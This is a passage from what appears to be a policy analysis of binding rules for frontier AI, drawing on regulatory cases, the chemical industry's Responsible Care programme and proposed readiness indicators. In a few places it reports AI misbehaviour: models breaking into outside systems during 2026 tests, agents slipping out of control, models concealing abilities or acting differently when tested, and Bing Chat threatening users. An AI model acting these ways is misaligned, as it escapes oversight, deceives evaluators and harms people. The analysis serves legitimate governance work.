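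Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that only they can afford to follow. Ferguson has similarly warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for a "moat" against competitors. AI Central extends the complaint to the accord, arguing that if Congress turned the four layers into law, the signers would have written the rules and complied with them in advance, while open-weight developers and smaller companies would have to build the same internal structure from scratch.

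The charge fits some of Amodei's measures better than others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators have fixed costs that are harder for small companies to bear, although legislators can exempt those companies, as California did for its main duties. A waiting period would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would hold back the companies with the strongest models and give others time to catch up. That makes it an odd rule for an established company to want if it is trying to keep rivals out. The leaders could still benefit if the same wait applied to everyone and spared them an expensive race.

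A rule is not wrong just because its supporters stand to gain from it, and both sides of this dispute have something to gain. The industry also lobbied to shorten the June review from 90 days to 30, and a voluntary accord leaves companies freer than a law would. A legislator could reduce the risk of capture by giving smaller companies, outside experts and the public a say in the standards. Neither the accord nor the three companies' private talks guarantee them that say.

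### The UK's conditions for binding measures

The British government was more explicit than the American one about what would justify a law. In February 2024, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a consultation. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, without a new statute. DSIT thought that every country would eventually need legislation for the most capable general-purpose systems, but only "once understanding of risk has matured".

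DSIT's conditions for binding measures on such systems were, in substance, that:

1. existing measures to reduce the risks were no longer adequate
2. the government had identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
3. it was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would implement voluntary measures effectively
4. it could not deal with the risks effectively by using existing legal powers
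5. it was satisfied that it could reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition

The first and third conditions resemble the two in the American test for consumer products. The third is fairly easy to meet, because the government needs only to lack confidence in voluntary measures, not to prove they have failed. The phrase "all relevant parties" makes it easier still, since one important company ignoring its promises could be enough.

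The fifth condition can weigh against legislation, since ministers must be satisfied that a law would not do too much harm to innovation. They could agree that voluntary measures had failed and still decline to legislate. None of the conditions sets a numerical threshold, and DSIT did not provide for an independent assessor or a final deadline. The American product test is vague too, but Congress put it in a statute and courts can review how the agency applies it. The British conditions were government policy, which the next government could ignore.

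In its May 2024 report on the governance of AI, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended that the next government give Parliament a quarterly review, including an assessment of whether the criteria for legislation had been met. This would have made the criteria a test that the government had to apply regularly. DSIT had promised an update by the end of 2024 on new responsibilities for developers of the most capable systems, but Sunak's party lost power in July.

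### A bill promised and postponed

Labour won that election with a manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Later that month, the new government set out its legislative plans in the King's Speech. It said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for these developers, but it did not list a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

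No bill came in 2025. The Guardian reported in February that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration. In June the paper reported that Kyle now planned a more comprehensive bill, also covering copyright, for the next session of Parliament. Combining the two subjects meant that the safety provisions had to wait for AI companies and the creative industries to settle a dispute that has little to do with whether frontier models are dangerous.

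By September 2026 a parliamentary committee was again calling for a dedicated AI bill. In a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

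Neither Sunak's government nor its Labour successors appear to have published a formal assessment against the 2024 conditions. Labour promised a law and then postponed it without saying whether the conditions had been met. The reported reasons for the delay were relations with Washington and the scope of the bill, and Burnham has added the need for international agreement, but none of these was among the five conditions.

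The British government could easily have examined at least one condition of its own test. A third of the companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, had not published one by late 2025. A minister could have argued that those companies were too minor to matter, but that would still have meant applying the test. British ministers had used a similar count to justify their law on connected devices.

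The case for seeking agreement first is reasonable. Most frontier developers are based abroad, and a company might withhold a product from a medium-sized market rather than change how it trains its models. Common principles would also spare companies from conflicting national rules. But Britain regulated connected devices without waiting for a treaty, even though most of them also come from foreign manufacturers. Its law applied to those manufacturers through the products they sold in British shops.

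The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so either could block or dilute the compact. Its leaders usually meet late in the year, so a British bill that waited for them would probably not reach Parliament before 2028, four years after DSIT published its conditions.

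## Which readiness indicators work, and how frontier AI measures up

British ministers set conditions for an AI law but apparently never applied them. Other governments also chose indicators of readiness, but an accident, a deadline or a change in politics usually determined when binding rules arrived.

| Case | Trigger | Indicators used | Could anyone measure them? | Who judged | From voluntary standard to binding rule | What decided the outcome |
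|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial spaceflight | End date of a ban on rules | The FAA's 22 indicators | Mostly not | The FAA advised, Congress decided | No rule yet, about 10 years after the first standards | Congress kept moving the date |
| North American power grid | The 2003 blackout | None set in advance; later, FERC's review of each standard | Yes, once standards included measures of compliance | Congress, then FERC | About 45 years | The blackout, and a draft law the industry already supported |
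| US portable generators | A finding that voluntary standards fall short | Adequacy and substantial compliance | Yes, with years of work, but there was no pass mark | CPSC | No rule yet, almost nine years after the first carbon monoxide standard | Still open, after a slow evaluation and upheaval at the agency |
| US dressers | A standard that met criteria in a statute | Test conditions set by Congress | Yes, from the standard's text | CPSC | Less than a year for the revised standard | Congress had written the pass mark |
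| UK connected devices | Ministers' decision | Share of manufacturers with a disclosure policy | Yes, every year, from public data | Ministers | Five and a half years | Low uptake and a ready-made standard |
| EU high-risk AI | Fixed dates, after legislators rejected a condition | Whether standards, guidance and authorities were in place | Partly, since "adequate" support had no definition | The Council and Parliament | The law came first, and its duties start in December 2027 | Late standards and an approaching deadline |
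| Frontier AI in California | Legislation | Whether major developers had safety frameworks and reported consistently | Partly | The legislature and governor | Just over two years | A narrower bill after a veto |

### Pass marks, data and deadlines

The quickest move from a voluntary standard to a binding rule was for dressers. It helped that Congress had specified in advance what the standard had to achieve, and that work on furniture stability had already been done. The agency that issued the dresser rule has worked on generators for almost 20 years, under a test that doesn't specify what counts as passing.

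The lack of a readiness threshold matters when the evidence is mixed, as it was when the FAA and the spaceflight operators disagreed in 2023, but it does little harm when the evidence is as one-sided as the British count of disclosure policies.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that no major framework for regulating AI gives acceptable risk as a number. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set an acceptable failure rate for an AI system and the conditions in which it applies. Assessors would then use statistical tests to estimate an upper bound on the system's real failure rate, without needing access to its internals.

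Levy and Perl's proposal suits their example, an automated braking system, better than a frontier model. Their tests cover errors caused by random variation in the input but not deliberate attacks, while frontier safety frameworks largely address people misusing a model or a model acting against its instructions. Refusal rates are an unreliable substitute. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A company could therefore pass or fail a fixed refusal-rate threshold depending on how the tester formatted the requests.

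Whoever holds the data has some control over the quality of the evidence. Spaceflight companies kept their safety data private, so RAND's researchers could not examine their practices directly. The British count avoided this problem by using web pages that anyone could check.

Deadlines helped when companies had reason to believe them. The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI finished just before the Commission could have imposed common rules instead, though the timing does not prove that the threat worked. In spaceflight, Congress has postponed the end of the learning period so often that a company would be rash to spend much money preparing for it to end in 2028. The EU has now postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems once, and companies will take its deadlines less seriously if it does so again.

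It is harder to tell whether standards mature before regulation or because of it. Generator makers went a decade without a comparable carbon monoxide standard, then published two within 18 months of a proposed federal rule. The grid's standards body added measures of compliance to its standards when enforcement was close. But the EU's AI standards were late even though it had passed a law and set deadlines. Deadlines may work better when the experts writing a standard already have the knowledge they need. Generator makers could adapt known technology, and power companies were writing down rules they already followed. The European committee had to work out what counts as accurate or robust for many kinds of AI system.

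### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The chemical industry is a well-studied test of voluntary rules without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, much as AI developers do under frontier safety frameworks.

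In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program had reduced pollution. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

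Companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to join the program. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress that the program had not caused.

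The study's models explain little of the variation in improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

Later research found worse results for pollution and much better results for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies choosing whether to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equaled roughly three and a half years of reductions.

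A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a similar split in research on voluntary pollution programs more generally.

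One possible explanation is that an accident damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, voluntary AI frameworks should work best against failures that harm the developer and worst against those that mostly harm others.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators regulate themselves. Earlier researchers had judged the institute highly successful. It oversaw fewer companies than Responsible Care did and had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Frontier AI also has few companies, but no American regulator has comparable authority over them.

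King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programs depend on outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and on impartial compliance checks. Responsible Care moved toward such checks by making independent certification mandatory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

All of these pollution studies needed data that companies would probably not have volunteered. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries because they had no equivalent reporting. A binding duty to disclose emissions let researchers find out whether the voluntary program worked.

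### Six indicators that two people could score alike

An indicator is useful if people who disagree about regulation would still give it the same score. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) works toward this by defining each score, tying every judgment to a specific provision and recording the cutoff date for evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) tested agreement directly by having a second person rate seven of 20 possible AI controls on a four-point scale. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Seven items are too few to show that a scale is reliable, but a regulator could easily run such a check before relying on its indicators.

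The indicators below draw on the problems in the earlier cases. The 20 developers are the 12 whose frameworks SaferAI scored, the six it listed as having promised but not published one, plus Alibaba and DeepSeek. The ratings for reporting and regulators cover the EU, Britain and the United States.

| Indicator | Met | Partly met | Unmet | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered: share of the 20 developers with a published safety framework | 90% or more | 50% to 89% | Below 50% | Partly met (60%) |
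| Agreement on content: the median framework's score, as a share of the score from combining all companies' best provisions | 90% or more | 50% to 89% | Below 50% | Unmet (33%) |
| Third-party verification: share of the 20 developers for which an independent body has published, in the past year, a check of whether the company followed its whole framework | 90% or more | 50% to 89% | Below 50% | Unmet |
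| Incident reporting: what the law makes companies report to an authority by a deadline | Serious harm and near misses, including those in testing | Serious harm, but few or no near misses | Nothing | Partly met |
| Regulator expertise: legal power to demand access to models, and staff who have tested a frontier model in the past year | One public body has both | Public bodies have one or the other | No public body has either | Partly met |
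| Harm if rules wait: the same kind of failure reaching people or systems outside the company in the past year | At two or more companies | At one company | At none | Met |

The cut-offs are choices, and a government could reasonably pick others. What matters is that it picks them before looking at the results.

Harm belongs in a separate category because it concerns whether rules are needed, while the other indicators concern whether rules would work. The FAA's list mixed the two. Averaging all the indicators together would hide cases where a rule is urgent but difficult to write.

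### The evidence behind the ratings

Twelve of the 20 developers (60%) had a framework at the last full count, in late 2025. The rating would stay the same with any upper cut-off above 60% and any lower one at or below it. The eight without a framework include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Their absence matters because, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, independent assessments put leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models by mid-2026. That 12 developers already have a framework shows that requiring one is practicable, but the requirement would have to reach the other eight.

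Agreement on content is much weaker. The median framework in SaferAI's study scored 18%, a third of the 54% that a company would get by copying its peers' best provisions. That ratio, a third overall, is 44% for analyzing risks, 39% for treating them, 34% for identifying them and 27% for governance. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the low governance figure. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasoning for all 780 of their scores, so a second assessor can check them. The scores are from 2025, and several companies have revised their frameworks since. The companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code have accepted a common text, but each can still define its own risk tiers.

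Anthropic comes closest to third-party verification, but it is only one company, and METR's published reviews covered only parts of its work. Six companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but hiring them will not change the rating, because it does not by itself produce a published check. Outside checks matter most when a promise is expensive to keep. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the argument that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

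The EU and California already require reports of incidents involving serious harm, and New York will from January. These laws don't cover most near misses. California says it had to investigate OpenAI to learn how often the company had lost control of its agents in testing.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. "Relatively stable" leaves room for judgment, and the ratings cover governments rather than companies. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that governments find it easier to set standards than to set up incident reporting.

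Legal power and technical skill are mostly in different institutions. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models, but so far it is only known to have requested information. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the companies' consent and has no power to test without it. The US federal government's pre-release review is voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that California's law covers reporting but gives nobody authority over deployment. The World Internet Conference judged that only seven of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for organizing, funding and carrying out AI governance.

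The rating for harm is based on the break-ins of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered outside systems during tests. Nobody has reported a death or injury from them. The rating therefore reflects repeated failures of one type under voluntary frameworks and can't predict how serious the next one will be.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An indicator that counts events gives no warning of a disaster that has never happened, so a government also has to consider test results like these.

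The ratings support some rules more than others. Governments can require companies to report near misses before they agree on capability thresholds, and the break-ins are a good reason to do so now. Auditors can already check whether a company kept the commitments in its framework. The ratings give less support to a legal limit on a model's capabilities, because companies and regulators have not agreed on how to measure them.

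### The argument over waiting

In 1980 the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. A technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and by the time they understand the effects, it is hard to change. Bengio and colleagues call the version facing AI policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable.

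*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues against writing detailed rules early. It compares high-level principles, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a set protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they also go out of date and encourage box-ticking. At the time, much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on training with human feedback, but new research suggested that changing a model's internal representations might work better. A law that required the older method would have discouraged companies from trying the newer one.

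OpenAI's decision to rewrite a framework whose thresholds mostly date from 2023 supports them.

This argument against detailed rules is still compatible with binding ones. Schuett and colleagues want governments to make the principles mandatory from the start, have regulators and outside experts oversee compliance closely, and urgently build the regulators' expertise. More specific rules would follow as good practice emerges.

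Their advice depends on several assumptions, two of which help to explain the cases. The first is that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with vague duties. This is plausible for companies worth billions but less so for a small firm selling recruitment software, so EU governments had good reason to want fixed dates and finished standards for high-risk systems. The second is that a regulator can judge a company's practices even if it could not have designed them, which only helps if the regulator is allowed to judge. California has adopted the recommended flexibility without the oversight, since no agency there can reject a weak framework.

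A stricter version of waiting would delay new duties until there is better evidence of harm. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to depart from existing regulation only once they understand the risks that AI adds to those of existing computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him and replies that the available evidence is biased, and that demanding more before acting can prevent people from collecting it.

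Part of the bias arises because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect. A good record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

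Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Process regulation might require developers to register models, assess risks, accept outside assessments and report incidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting sooner, because reports supply the missing evidence. The Toxics Release Inventory supplied such evidence for chemicals.

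Casper and colleagues also complain that calls for "evidence-based" policy are often vague about when the evidence would be sufficient. One prominent proposal, from 17 researchers, set four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on the added risk from AI in each category. Casper and colleagues argue that existing reports could already count as meeting them. These milestones have the same fault as the FAA's indicators, since nobody can tell from them when regulators should stop waiting.

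The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is less convincing. Those industries cast doubt on harms for which scientists had substantial evidence, whereas in early 2025 the direct evidence of catastrophic harm from AI was thin. A request for evidence can be reasonable even when the company making it would benefit from delay.

Casper and colleagues also expect process rules to be a light burden, since the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. But after power grid standards became law, companies and auditors spent years documenting trivial violations. A reporting duty for AI therefore needs a threshold that excludes minor faults.

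The two papers differ less on what governments should do than their titles suggest. Both favor binding duties on risk assessment, disclosure and outside scrutiny, and both accept that poor understanding can be a reason to hold back on detailed limits. Their main disagreement is with people who want no new duties until harm is proven. The break-ins of 2026 have made that position harder to defend, because much of what the public knows about them depends on what companies chose to disclose.

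### Whether lessons from slower industries carry over

AI changes much faster than blinds, aircraft or power lines. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The EU has postponed the duties for sensitive uses of AI by 16 months:

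16 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.4 doublings, and 2^(16/3.6) ≈ 22

If the pace held, models at the end of the delay could manage tasks about 22 times as long as models at the start could. With a doubling time of 7.2 months, the increase would be less than fivefold. These figures are a rough guide to how far the technology could move from what standards writers had in mind. METR's tasks are largely about software, so a 22-fold increase does not mean that a recruitment system will become 22 times better or more dangerous.

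Some of the older methods would work poorly at that speed. Federal regulators could approve flawed grid standards and wait years for improvements because trees and power lines behave much as they did in 2007. A faulty test for AI could be obsolete before anyone corrected it. Even under the quick procedure for infant products, in which a revised standard becomes binding after 180 days, AI time horizons could triple before the revision took effect.

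Learning from accidents is the indicator that transfers least well to frontier AI. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, while some harms from AI could be irreversible and a model might conceal dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Each new model also starts a new safety record, and developers replace their models long before that record could be as long as spaceflight would need.

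The lessons about incentives should apply better to frontier AI, because they depend little on how fast a technology changes. A company that grades itself has reasons to be generous, whether it makes solvents or language models. In any industry, companies take a deadline less seriously when legislators keep moving it, and a regulator without data has to rely on what the industry tells it.

Rapid change weakens the case for detailed rules but makes waiting riskier. Lawmakers could address both problems by putting the duty in law and letting a regulator accept new tests without writing a new rule each time, as the FAA does for small aircraft. But the FAA accepted its first standards more than eight months after its rule took effect. At METR's pace, AI time horizons would grow almost fivefold in eight months, so an AI regulator would have to decide within weeks whether a test was good enough.
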